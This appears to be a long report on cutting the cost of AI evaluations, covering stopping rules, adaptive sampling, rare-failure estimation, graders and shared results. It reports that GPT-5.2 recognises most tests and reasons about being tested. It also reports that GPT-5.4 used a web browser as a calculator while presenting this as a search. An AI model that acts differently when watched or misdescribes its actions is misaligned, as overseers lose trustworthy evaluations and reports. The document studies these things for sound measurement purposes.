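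Stopping early is riskiest when success is rare but important, as in a test for a dangerous ability. If the estimated success rate is below 1%, *optstop* multiplies the width of the range by five before comparing it with the target. The nine settings never triggered this rule, so Pilditch tested it on simulated data with a true success rate of about 0.65%. The software stopped after 120 runs and estimated 2.7% without the rule, but continued to 910 runs and estimated 0.8% with it.

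A narrow range can still miss the true pass rate. In another simulation, ranges meant to contain it 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. The software also has a fallback rule that stops testing when the range is no longer shrinking much, even if it is wider than the target. A tester who needs a guaranteed error rate, for example to decide whether an agent meets a legal limit, should use Wald's test or an anytime-valid interval instead.

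### Giving more runs to uncertain items

In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026) choose which item to run next, usually with the goal of counting the items a system passes reliably, for example more than 90% of the time. A single run can badly overstate that count. In one run, an agent passed 17 of 27 web-research questions from GAIA, but repeated runs showed that it most likely had a pass rate above 90% on only six.

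The method keeps a range of plausible pass rates for each item. Suppose all pass rates are equally plausible at the start and three items have had ten runs each:

| Passes in ten runs | Probability that the pass rate is above 90% |
|---|---|
| 10 | 69% |
| 8 | 9% |
| 5 | 0.03% |

The item with five passes is almost certainly below the limit, so another run would be wasted. The item with ten passes is the least certain, so it gets the next run. It would need 28 passes in a row to reach a probability of 95%.

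Compared with running every item equally often, this method needed 43–44% fewer runs on two agent benchmarks and over 50% fewer on MT-Bench, where another model judged which of two models gave the better answer. It saved no runs on JailbreakBench when the aim was to count the harmful requests that a model refuses more than 95% of the time. The model refused nearly all of them almost every time, so each request needed many runs to confirm such a high rate. When the required refusal rate was 80% or lower, the method needed 54–84% fewer runs. Evaluators should set the required rate according to the harm from an answered request, even if a lower rate would take fewer runs to test.

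The method can fail badly if its statistical model is wrong. In one experiment, Kher and colleagues asked AI graders to score 100 answers from 1 to 5 and counted how many a grader would usually give a 5. One version of the model assumed that a grader's scores for an answer cluster around a single value, but one grader gave some answers mostly scores at the two ends of the scale. In that case, the model's 90% range for the count contained the true count in only 13–23% of trials. The method kept having the answers with split scores graded again because they looked the most uncertain, and this narrowed the wrong model's range sooner. Without the assumption, the range contained the true count in 98–100% of trials.

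Cheng and colleagues avoid this risk because their guarantee depends only on the random choice of runs. A tester who prefers a Bayesian method can reserve some runs for randomly chosen items and check whether the model predicts those results well.

### Finding the best of many systems

Statisticians call the search for the best of several systems a *bandit* problem, after a gambler who must find the best of several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") by playing them. A simple solution, similar to Flash-HELM, is to test all the systems on a small batch of tasks, drop those clearly behind the leader, and repeat with the rest.

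The saving depends on the gaps between systems. If two systems each pass about half their runs, narrowing the 95% margin on their difference to 20 points takes 48 runs of each, while narrowing it to 5 points takes 768. Suppose one of ten systems leads a close rival by 5 points and the other eight by 20. Giving every system 768 runs takes 7,680 runs. Dropping the eight weak systems after 48 runs each reduces the total to 1,920. A real test would need somewhat more, because checking repeatedly raises the risk of dropping the best system by mistake. Hsu and Shekhar cite recent work on anytime-valid methods for this problem.

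Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026), in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, rank all the systems instead of finding only the best. Their program estimates each system's ability with item response theory, starting with at least ten items per system. It then calculates how likely each system is to be better than the one ranked just below it. If that probability is clear enough, the program leaves the pair alone. Among the systems in the uncertain pairs, it next tests the one with the highest value of

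SE² / ((n + 1) × c)

where SE is the standard error of the system's ability, n is the number of items it has already had and c is its cost per item. Testing either member of a pair helps to separate them, so the program starts with the cheaper one if they are otherwise equal. Because the squared standard error falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, a system that costs a tenth as much ends up with about three times as many items. This is the same square-root rule as in Neyman allocation.

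The researchers tested the program on summaries, translations and other tasks with continuous scores, ranking four models at a time. It used 87 items in total across the four, or 2% of a full evaluation. It put about 87% of pairs of models in the same order as the full evaluation, compared with about 81% for random items at the same cost. Stopping early and favouring cheap models cut the cost by 39% compared with giving every model as many items as the most-tested one, and made the rankings only slightly less accurate.

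The program's confident judgments about pairs were right 99% of the time. But it labeled 51% of pairs as ties, compared with only 26% in the full evaluation. The budget of about 20 items per model was often too small for the program to meet its own stopping rule, which would have taken 30 to 100 items.

The 2% also excludes calibration, which requires full results from earlier models. Balkır and colleagues calculate that the testing saved makes up for this extra work after about 70 models. A public leaderboard may test that many, but a hospital choosing between four products will not, so it would benefit only if someone had already published the calibration data. The risk of error also grows with the length of the ranking. If each comparison has a 5% risk of error, a ranking of five models has an 18% risk of at least one wrong order.

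### Close contests, waiting time and unequal tests

Separating two nearly equal systems takes many runs under any stopping rule. Shrinking the margin of error on their difference to 2 points takes about 4,800 runs of each system if both pass half their runs. On one of the measures that Balkır and colleagues used, all the models were within 0.7% of each other, and their program reported 98% of pairs as ties. A buyer comparing systems this close can usually stop testing and choose by price.

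Waiting for each result slows sequential tests, as it does adaptive ones. With three-hour tasks and one run at a time, Wald's test would take almost a week for an agent that fails 2% of its runs. Running 20 tasks at once and checking the limits after each batch would cut this to about nine hours on average, or three batches totaling 60 runs. Testing several systems or topics at once also helps. In *optstop*, each combination of model and task stops separately, so machines that finish one can move to another.

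An adaptive test can also treat two systems differently. If one gets 30 runs of a difficult item and the other gets three, some of the difference between their estimates may come from the test itself. Kher and colleagues therefore propose choosing the item that would be most informative about both systems together, then running both on it. They simulated a comparison on 50 items, with only 25 runs per system:

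| How the runs were allocated | Chose the better system | Both systems had identical tests |
|---|---|---|
| Every item in turn | 73.5% | always |
| Separately for each system | 91.8% | in 6% of trials |
| Jointly | 84.1% | always |

With twice as many runs, both adaptive methods chose correctly more than 99% of the time. A team that only wants to pick the better system for its own use can allocate runs separately. A public agency awarding a contract has a good reason to use the joint method, because a losing bidder could otherwise object that it faced a different test.

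## Testing for rare failures

An agent that passes every run may still have a fault that the test was too small to reveal. If the agent fails a share p of its runs, the chance that n independent runs all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit for its failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, which gives

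p ≈ 3 / n

This is the *rule of three*. The number of runs it demands is affordable or hopeless depending on the price of a run:

| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed, all passing | Cost at $0.01 a run | Cost at $20 a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $3 | $6,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $300 | $600,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | $30,000 | $60 million |

Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs if none fail and about 47,000 if one does. Measuring a rate takes more runs than ruling one out. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, calculate that estimating a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 10% of that rate takes 10 million runs. When no run fails, the result can't distinguish a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰, as *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) notes.

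Stopping rules don't remove this limit. The software that Pilditch describes tests for longer when successes look rare, but the extra runs still come out of the budget. If the payment agent passed all 848 runs it was given under the detection rule, its failure rate could still be 1 in 280. The runs must also resemble independent draws from real use, and 300 repeats of the same 100 tasks would not.

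The rule also means that after n clean runs, the tester can expect at most about three failures in the next n uses. For a booking agent that takes 200 calls a day, a clean test of 30,000 runs means the tester can expect at most about three failures in five months. ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day, according to *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026). At that volume, the same test would allow about three failures a second. Even a rate of one in a million would mean 2,500 failures a day.

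### Importance sampling

A failure can be rare because few inputs trigger it, or because the model rarely gives a bad answer to a particular input. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal et al., 2026) measured the second kind by putting 313 harmful requests to five models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most likely answer. It gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it answered each request 10,000 times, which took 3.1 million answers in total.

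*Importance sampling* reduces the number. The tester draws answers from an altered model that fails often, then gives each failure a weight:

weight = chance that the original model gives this answer / chance that the altered model gives it

The estimated failure rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of answers, the same correction as in the tax audits. If 100 of 500 answers from the altered model are harmful, and the original is 2,000 times less likely to give each of them, the estimate is 100 × (1 / 2,000) / 500, or 1 in 10,000.

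Angell and colleagues added a vector to their models' internal activations, calculating the vector from the difference between safe and unsafe examples. They needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling to produce matching estimates. But they left out requests that produced no harmful answer in 10,000 ordinary samples, so the comparison is weak evidence about rates far below 1 in 10,000.

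Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, tested much rarer events. They chose events whose true probabilities they could estimate independently, such as the appearance of particular tokens, and made the altered model by changing the original's weights. For token events with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even after counting the computation used for training. With 128 answers per estimate on the smaller of their two models, 95% of estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability, which is rough but accurate enough to distinguish one in a billion from one in a million. Both models were small by current standards, and a dangerous act by an agent is harder to define than the appearance of a token.

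The method works only if the altered model covers all the important ways the original can fail. Suppose the original fails by two routes, each with a probability of 1 in 20,000. The altered model fails by the first route in a fifth of its answers but by the second only once in a million. A sample of 500 answers will almost certainly miss the second route, and the estimate will be about half the true rate. About one sample in 2,000 will include a failure by the second route, and that single answer, with a weight of 50, will raise the estimate to about 10%, which is 1,000 times the true rate.

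A weight that large is a warning sign, as is disagreement between estimates from different altered models. Yang and colleagues stress that stable weights don't prove coverage, because the missing route may not have appeared in the sample. If the tester draws a tenth of the answers from the original model and accounts for this in the weights, no weight can exceed 10. This prevents the wild overestimate, but the tester still learns almost nothing about a route that never appears.

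Importance sampling also requires access that many testers lack. Angell and colleagues needed the model's weights, which developers of the most advanced models rarely share. The method produces many failures on purpose, and *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) warns that this may be dangerous if the failures are severe. For example, an agent altered to delete files often needs to be tested in an environment where the files don't matter.

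### Searching first, then estimating

Red-teamers search for inputs that make a model fail. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that such a search shows where a model fails but not how often. To estimate the failure rate, the tester has to track how far the search has moved from ordinary inputs.

Kim and colleagues did this for nine school mathematics problems with blanks for the names and numbers, which gave about 100,000 versions of each. Three fairly small models answered each version several times, and the majority answer counted. The search had four steps:

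1. draw versions at random and record which ones the model gets wrong;
2. make the values that appear in the wrong ones more likely;
3. repeat this for ten rounds;
4. draw versions from the resulting mix and weight each failure, as in importance sampling.

The search saves runs because failures cluster. On one problem, gpt-oss-20b made 82% of its errors when a certain fraction was 2/7. These are some of the savings, as the number of versions that plain random sampling needs divided by the number the search needs for the same precision:

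| Model and problem | Majority of 4 answers | Majority of 16 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, problem 6 | 1.1 | 156 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, problem 4 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, problem 6 | 5.4 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, problem 0 | 3.7 | 16 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, problem 4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

The 156-fold saving is an outlier, and most of the others were between 1-fold and 17-fold. Voting removes random errors but leaves the ones a model makes consistently, so failures cluster more when the vote includes more answers. The search would save less for a product that answers only once. Each version also counts as one run however many answers it takes, so a majority vote of 16 requires 16 times as many answers as there are runs, with or without the search. The savings also come from the best of several settings, which a tester wouldn't know in advance.

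"Five nines" means 99.999% reliability, or one failure in 100,000. Most of the failure rates that Kim and colleagues measured precisely were higher, around 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. For models that never failed on a problem, they report an upper limit of about 1 in 190,000, but this took a million runs. Without failures to guide it, the search becomes plain random sampling. The measurements still distinguished models that a normal benchmark would score as equal. On one problem, gpt-oss-20b failed 0.025% of the time and Qwen2.5-Math-7B 0.061%.

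If failures don't cluster, the margins of error will be no narrower than with random sampling, as on problem 4. More seriously, the search may find one cluster and miss another, which again produces an estimate that is too low but looks precise. Starting several searches from different random samples is a sensible check.

Most real inputs aren't templates with blanks. Eshra and colleagues instead use *multilevel splitting*, or subset simulation, which approaches the failure in stages. To find how often a model produces an extremely long answer, they run a set of random prompts and keep the 10% with the longest answers. They then create variations of those prompts, discard any whose answers are shorter than the shortest answer kept, and again keep the top 10%. After three such stages, if 10% of answers in the fourth exceed the final limit, the estimated rate is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. With 300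 prompts at each stage, this takes about 1,200 runs, compared with the 30,000 needed to rule out that rate by random sampling.

Eshra and colleagues applied the method to 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 runs each. The method needs only the models' answers, but it relies on a score that rises as the model gets closer to failing. Answer length is such a score. Whether an agent deleted a database is not, because a true-or-false result doesn't show how close the agent came. If the score is a poor guide, repeated estimates will vary widely. The estimated rates apply only to the test's artificial prompts, which the researchers built from random numbers. They say explicitly that the rates aren't estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in use.

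Liu and colleagues apply splitting within a single answer. Their program pauses while the model is writing and uses a guide to pick out partial answers that look likely to turn harmful. It copies those, drops some of the others and adjusts each answer's weight in the estimate to compensate. The estimates are correct on average with any guide, but a bad guide makes individual estimates useless. For toxic stories with a probability of about 1 in 80,000, the method was twice as efficient as ordinary sampling with the best guide. With a random guide, it was less than a fifth as efficient as ordinary sampling, and 91% of its estimates were zero.

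Splitting has an advantage when the definition of a failure changes. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity limit after drawing their samples, which made failures over six times as common. When they reused the samples to estimate the new rate, two methods that steer the model towards the original kind of failure gave estimates about 60% too low. Estimates from splitting were within 15%, because every word came from the original model.

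### Extrapolating from the worst scores

A tester can also forecast failures without having seen any. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the chance that each query produces a harmful answer, which can be tiny but measurable. The more queries people send, the riskier the worst of them is likely to be. The researchers found that this growth often follows a pattern:

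−log(highest risk among n queries) ≈ C × n⁻ᵏ

where C and k are constants that they fit to the ten riskiest queries in the test. If the riskiest of 100 queries succeeds once in 100 million attempts, and the riskiest of 1,000 succeeds once in 10,000, each tenfold increase halves the number of zeros. The forecast is then 1 in 100 for the riskiest of 10,000 queries and 1 in 10 for the riskiest of 100,000.

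Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Using 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, they came within a factor of ten in 86% of cases. Across all their test sizes, the forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. A low forecast can leave a real failure in place, which is more worrying than the effort wasted on a high one. In most of the experiments, they saved money by measuring the chance of one fixed harmful sentence, which understates the chance of any harmful answer.

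The forecast assumes that live queries resemble the test queries and that the ten riskiest already follow the pattern. Small differences in wording can make the first assumption false, and a test set with one wording per request would miss their effect. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request 25 times without trying to break the safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the riskiest rewording raised Llama-3.1-8B's chance of a harmful answer from about 1 in 8 million to 28%.

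A bad fit can be hard to notice. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) compared how quickly extreme toxicity scores thin out under different conditions. When Zhou fitted the 100 highest scores from 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's input seemed to change the shape of the tail by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009. The fit to the smaller sample had passed the standard test. Another error arose because the scores can't exceed 1 and piled up near that limit. This made extreme results look much more common than they were until Zhou converted the scores to a scale without limits.

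Zhou recommends setting a minimum number of extreme scores in advance, checking the fit, and repeating the fit with slightly different cut-offs. If the answer changes with the cut-off, the tester shouldn't extrapolate. A tester can also use a small part of a larger test to forecast its worst result, then compare the forecast with the actual result. This check uses little of the evaluation budget, but it only covers forecasts up to the size of the larger test, which is far below a billion queries.

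### When test runs don't stand for real use

All these methods estimate a failure rate for some set of inputs. If real users send different inputs, or the model behaves differently in a test, extra runs make the estimate more precise but don't bring it closer to the failure rate in real use.

Recent models can recognise most tests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 whether records of its own work came from tests or real use. It labelled 98.9–100% of the records from conventional evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. Typical clues were exam-style questions and requests for a file called solution.py. A model that can recognise a test doesn't necessarily act on that knowledge, but GPT-5.2 reasoned explicitly about being tested in 1.2–26.8% of runs in alignment evaluations,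 compared with 0.018% of real conversations.

Williams and colleagues propose testing a new model before release by replaying real conversations. They cut off a conversation with an older model after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. A grader counts the bad replies, and the count serves as a forecast that the developer can check after release. GPT-5.2 showed signs of recognising a test about as rarely in these replays as in real use.

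The replays correctly predicted the direction of change in 92% of cases where the rate of a misbehaviour later changed by at least half, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. Overall, they were no more accurate than assuming that every rate would stay the same, partly because many did. The largest error was for GPT-5.4's use of the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Most of that error came from differences between the replay software and the live product.

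The rule of three still applies to replays. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a replay of one million has less than a 10% chance of including one. OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't see real conversations. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, as a substitute. Forecasts based on it were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data.

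### Reviewing live use

Once a system is in use, the tester can sample its records. The inputs are real, and the tester pays only for the review because the conversations have already taken place. If 3,000 randomly chosen records contain no failures, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 on the failure rate. At the appointment agent's prices, an automated grader could check those records for $150, while a person spending 15 minutes on each would cost $75,000. The limit assumes that the reviewer notices every failure, and it rises to 1 in 500 if the grader misses half of them.

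Reviewing a larger random share of the suspicious records finds more failures, and the correction for unequal chances of selection keeps the estimate unbiased. Suppose the appointment agent handles 100,000 calls a month, software flags 2,000 of them, and the department can afford 1,000 reviews:

| | Calls | Reviewed | Failures found | Each stands for | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
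| Flagged | 2,000 | 500 | 50 | 4 calls | 200 |
| Not flagged | 98,000 | 500 | 1 | 196 calls | 196 |

A random sample of 1,000 would have found about four failures instead of 51. Half of the estimated total depends on the single failure found among the unflagged calls. If reviewers had found none there, the upper bound from the rule of three would still have been 588 failures in that group. Neyman allocation, which gives the most precise estimate of the total, would put about 880 of the 1,000 reviews on unflagged calls. A department that mainly wants examples to fix should do nearly the reverse, while keeping enough unflagged reviews to discover failures the software misses. User complaints also deserve investigation, but they don't belong in the estimate because their chance of selection is unknown.

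It makes sense to spread the reviews over time because Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. Reviewers will also be unable to see some records. The Williams study excluded business customers, temporary chats and users who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data. In other cases, as Vadlamani and colleagues note, the correct answer arrives late or never, so a reviewer can't tell whether the system failed.

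Live review finds a failure only after it has happened. If reviewers read a random 1% of records, the first failure they see will on average be the hundredth to occur. That may be acceptable for wrong appointment times, so a department could reasonably move money for catching such faults from pre-release tests to live review. It isn't acceptable for mistaken large payments or leaked medical records, so the department has to rely mainly on pre-release tests to catch those. Live records also can't reveal an ability that nobody has tried to use, such as a model's ability to help with a pathogen.

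## Reusing results and using cheap graders

A model grader costs far less than human review, but it makes mistakes, and grading more runs doesn't remove them. If it scores the appointment agent's calls 5 points too high on average, 3,000 grades give a precise estimate that is 5 points too high. A tester can correct this error by having people review a small random sample of the same calls to measure it, and subtracting it from the grader's average. The same correction works for other cheap evidence, such as results from an older version of a system or from other models.

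### Correcting a cheap grader

Suppose a cheap grader scores N runs and people review a random n of them. The corrected estimate is

estimate = average cheap score on N runs + average (human score − cheap score) on n runs

If the grader's scores average 0.85, and people's scores on the reviewed runs average 0.05 lower than the grader's, the estimate is 0.80. Statisticians call this *prediction-powered inference*. Bowyer and colleagues' correction for shortened benchmarks has the same form.

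Let σ_cheap be the spread of the grader's scores and σ_residual the spread of the differences between human and cheap scores. If the grader's errors are unrelated to its scores, the variance of the estimate is σ_cheap²/N + σ_residual²/n. For a fixed budget, the variance is lowest when

n / N = (σ_residual / σ_cheap) × √(c_cheap / c_true)

where c_cheap and c_true are the costs of a cheap grade and a human review.

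For example, the differences between human and cheap scores might have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the cheap scores one of 0.4, with human reviews costing $20 each and cheap grades $0.05. The best ratio of reviews to grades is then 0.5 × √0.0025, or one review for every 40 grades. A budget of $1,000 pays for 45 reviews and 1,818 grades, which give a standard error of about 0.03. Spending the whole budget on 50 human reviews would give a standard error of about 0.06, and reaching 0.03 with human reviews alone would cost about $4,100.

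The gain depends on the quality of the grader. In this table, the human scores have the same spread throughout (0.45) and the budget is always $1,000:

| Spread of the differences | Cheap grades | Human reviews | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3,579 | 41 | 0.017 |
| 0.2 | 1,818 | 45 | 0.031 |
| 0.3 | 1,048 | 47 | 0.045 |
| 0.4 | 488 | 49 | 0.058 |
| No cheap grader | 0 | 50 | 0.063 |

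Most of the money still goes to people in every row. The grader mainly makes each human review more informative.

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive a more general version of the ratio and show when to ignore the cheap grader. At the prices above, the grader is useless once its average squared difference from the human score is almost as large as the variance of the human scores. For pass-or-fail scores, that squared difference is the share of runs on which the grader and the person disagree, and the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate. The limit is a disagreement rate of about 25% for a system that passes half its runs, but below 5% for one that passes 95%. A grader that disagrees with people on 5% of runs is therefore very helpful for evaluating the first system but doesn't help with the second.

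A tester can still benefit from the cheap scores by giving them less weight. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version of the estimator that multiplies every cheap score by a number λ. Setting λ to 0 uses human review alone, and setting it to 1 gives the estimate above. With a suitable λ, the estimate is at least as precise as human review alone. For the agent that passes 95% of its calls, if the grader's mistakes are split evenly between false passes and false failures, the best λ is just under 0.5 and lowers the variance by up to 22%. However, the tester has to estimate λ, and doing so from only a few reviews can add error.

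### Which runs people should review

The grader is usually more reliable on some runs than on others. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that a run's chance of human review should be proportional to the grader's typical error on that kind of run, up to a cut-off above which every run is reviewed. If the typical error is 0.1 on simple bookings and 0.3 on disputes about benefits, people should review disputes three times as often. Each difference between the human and grader scores then needs a weight to correct for the run's chance of selection, as in the tax audits.

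They tested the method on Chatbot Arena, a collection of comparisons between models' answers, by estimating how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1. The method reached a typical error of 5 points with about 40% of the usual budget. Both grades here came from models. The expensive one was a majority vote of ten evaluations by Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the cheap one came from a small model trained on other comparisons to predict that vote. Choosing which comparisons to send to the expensive grader was little better than picking them at random at the best ratio. The same was true on AttributedQA, where people judged whether a cited document supported an answer. Selection helped little because the cheap grader's confidence varied little and predicted its mistakes poorly. Savings were smaller when the researchers had no related data and first had to buy 200 expensive grades to set the ratio.

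A simpler approach uses the cheap scores only to draw a stratified sample. The tester sorts all runs by cheap score, divides them into ten equal groups and has people review the same share of each. For the 1,818 calls, that means four or five reviews in each group of about 182. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with more elaborate methods on three collections of human preferences and 19 question-answering systems. With the stratified sample, the best fixed correction of the kind above reduced the squared error by only another 1.00–5.27%, because sorting and correcting use much of the same information. People labelled a quarter of the items in these tests, a far larger share than the one in 40 calls reviewed here.

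Reviewing some groups more heavily than others sometimes gave larger gains, but it sometimes increased the error because the grader was confident about items on which people's scores varied widely. When the researchers used trial reviews to set each group's share of the reviews and then counted those trial reviews in the final estimate, intervals meant to contain the true score 95% of the time did so only 88–94% of the time. More precise scores for individual systems didn't always help to pick the best one. A department without a statistician can reasonably just sort the runs and sample every group equally.

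### Dividing queries among several graders

A model grader can give the same answer different scores on different attempts. Repeating the grading averages out this randomness, and some answers need more repeats than others. In *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026) first have the grader score every answer a few times, then send each further query to the answer with the highest ratio of estimated variance to number of scores so far. They tested this by having GPT-4.1 nano rate the helpfulness of 1,000 answers. After 50,000 queries, the largest error on any answer was 0.27 points, compared with 0.41 when every answer got the same number of queries. Splitting queries equally still left an error of 0.29 after 100,000 queries, so the method needed about half as many queries for similar accuracy. The initial scoring alone took about 20,000 queries, and the advantage disappeared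 with a poorly chosen setting.

With several graders, the tester also has to choose among them. Lee and colleagues prove that each answer needs only one, the grader with the lowest

cost per query × variance of its scores

Suppose one grader costs $0.01 per score with a variance of 0.09, and another costs $0.10 per score with a variance of 0.02. Cost times variance is 0.0009 for the first and 0.002 for the second. A dollar buys 100 scores from the first grader or ten from the second, and the average of the 100 is more precise. The best grader can differ from one answer to the next, for example if a small specialised model scores consistently on medical questions but erratically on legal ones.

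The proof assumes that every grader is right on average. In Lee and colleagues' tests on real ratings, the error levelled off above zero as the budget grew, possibly because the graders' average scores differed from the human consensus. More queries can't correct that difference, so a tester still needs a sample of human labels. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) covers grader queries and human labels with one budget. Its method sends each item to a suitable set of graders and samples human labels in proportion to the remaining uncertainty. This can give narrower intervals than using a single grader, but the gain varied with the graders' prices and errors.

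Sharing one correction between different kinds of work saves human reviews, but *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) warns that simply averaging corrections biases the results when the grader's errors differ between tasks. If a grader scores appointments 4 points too high and benefits 2 points too low, the average correction lowers both scores by 1 point, which leaves appointments 3 points too high and benefits 3 points too low.

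### Learning from earlier systems

A department that has evaluated similar systems before may not need new human reviews for a first estimate. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (Tan and Zrnic, 2026) uses past cases to estimate how far model grades tend to be from the truth. Suppose the department has human and model grades for 19 earlier agents, and the two averages never differed by more than 6 points. If the new agent is like a random addition to that group, there is a 95% chance that its gap isn't the largest of the 20, so the department can widen the model grader's interval by 6 points on each side. With 1,818 model grades, the margin is about 8 points either way, with at least 90% confidence. The 45 human reviews would give a margin of about 6 points with 95% confidence, so using past cases is less precise but requires no new human reviews. The guarantee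 no longer holds if the new agent differs from the earlier ones in a way that affects the grader.

A cheap grader also doesn't reduce the cost of producing the run it grades. The 1,818 calls above already existed, but testing the appointment agent before release would require new ones at $1.15 each, or $1.20 with grading. $1,000 would then pay for only 274 calls and 34 reviews, and the standard error would be 0.042 instead of 0.031.

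Fisch, Deutsch and colleagues (2026), in *CollabEval*, save the runs as well by predicting their results from other models. Their method has four steps:

1. make a table with a row for each model and a column for each item, and fill in the earlier models' results;
2. run the new model on a random share of the items;
3. have a program find patterns across the rows and predict the new model's missing results;
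4. average the predictions over all items, then add the average error on the items the new model did attempt.

The new model may resemble one earlier model in mathematics and another in creative writing, and the program can use both. To measure its prediction errors fairly, the program predicts each batch of the new model's results without using that batch.

Across five datasets in areas such as translation and software repair, this made intervals over 20% narrower on average when the new model had attempted only a small share of the items. Achieving the same improvement by adding runs would take at least 56% more runs. The method needed about 45% of the items to match the precision that ordinary sampling reached with 60%. Intervals for comparisons between two new models narrowed by over 30%, and running both models on the same items gave the best results. The gain was largest when the new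 model had attempted about 10–20% of the items and vanished as the share approached 100%.

Without the correction, the intervals contained the true score less often than they should, and in some cases the estimates were worse than the plain average of the attempted items. Ling and colleagues warn that earlier scores can pull a new model's estimate towards outdated patterns, and they recommend checking such methods on whole models that the program has never seen. With the correction, using unsuitable earlier models mostly makes estimates less precise. Fisch and colleagues found that even a set made up of the lowest-scoring models helped a little, while randomly chosen ones helped most.

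### Sharing results

These methods need item-by-item results from earlier models, which few organisations publish. According to Hugging Face, a developer, an academic group, an auditor and a journalist can each pay for nearly the same evaluation because none can reuse the others' results. Ndzomga's reproduction of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, for instance, cost $46,000, slightly more than the original. Hugging Face argues that using each expensive result twice would save more than all the methods for shortening benchmarks combined, though it gives no calculation.

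Published scores are sparse. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) collected 5,371 scores that developers had reported for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks. These cover only 10.3% of the possible pairs of configuration and benchmark, and for 38 of the benchmarks it was unclear whether developers had used the same settings.

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a shared format and a public collection for evaluation results. Each record includes who ran the evaluation, which model they tested, how they accessed it, the settings, and what the score means. An optional file holds the individual questions, answers and grades. Converters translate the output of three widely used testing programs into this format. By May 2026 the collection held more than 200,000 results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Batzner and colleagues conservatively estimate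 that rerunning these evaluations would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, excluding the extra cost of agents, repeated runs or human labels.

Much of the collection is too incomplete to replace a new test. The service that ran the model is missing or unknown in 98% of the records. On average across the 31 source formats, only 23% of records include the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. A buyer can use such records to make a shortlist, but should rerun a random sample of the items before relying on a score.

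### Testing a shared model once

When many systems use one model, a department can test the model once and reuse the result for all of them. Suppose 20 assistants share a model, and a full evaluation of each takes 1,000 runs. Of these, 600 test general knowledge and how the model handles dangerous requests, and 400 test the assistant's own instructions, tools and safeguards. Evaluating every assistant in full takes 20,000 runs. Running the 600 model tests once and the other 400 for each assistant takes 8,600.

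This assumes that the model behaves the same way inside every assistant. The department can check by repeating a random 30 of the 600 shared tests in each assistant, which brings the total to 9,200 runs. If an assistant's behaviour differs from the model's on 10% of the shared tests, there is a 96% chance that the 30 include at least one of those tests. An assistant that fails this check needs its own full evaluation.

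Findings about what a model can do carry over to the systems built on it better than findings about what it can't do. If the model can explain how to make a poison, every system that uses it needs a safeguard against that. But a system may succeed at a task the model failed, because better tools may make up for the weakness, as a suitable scaffold did for o3 on software repairs.

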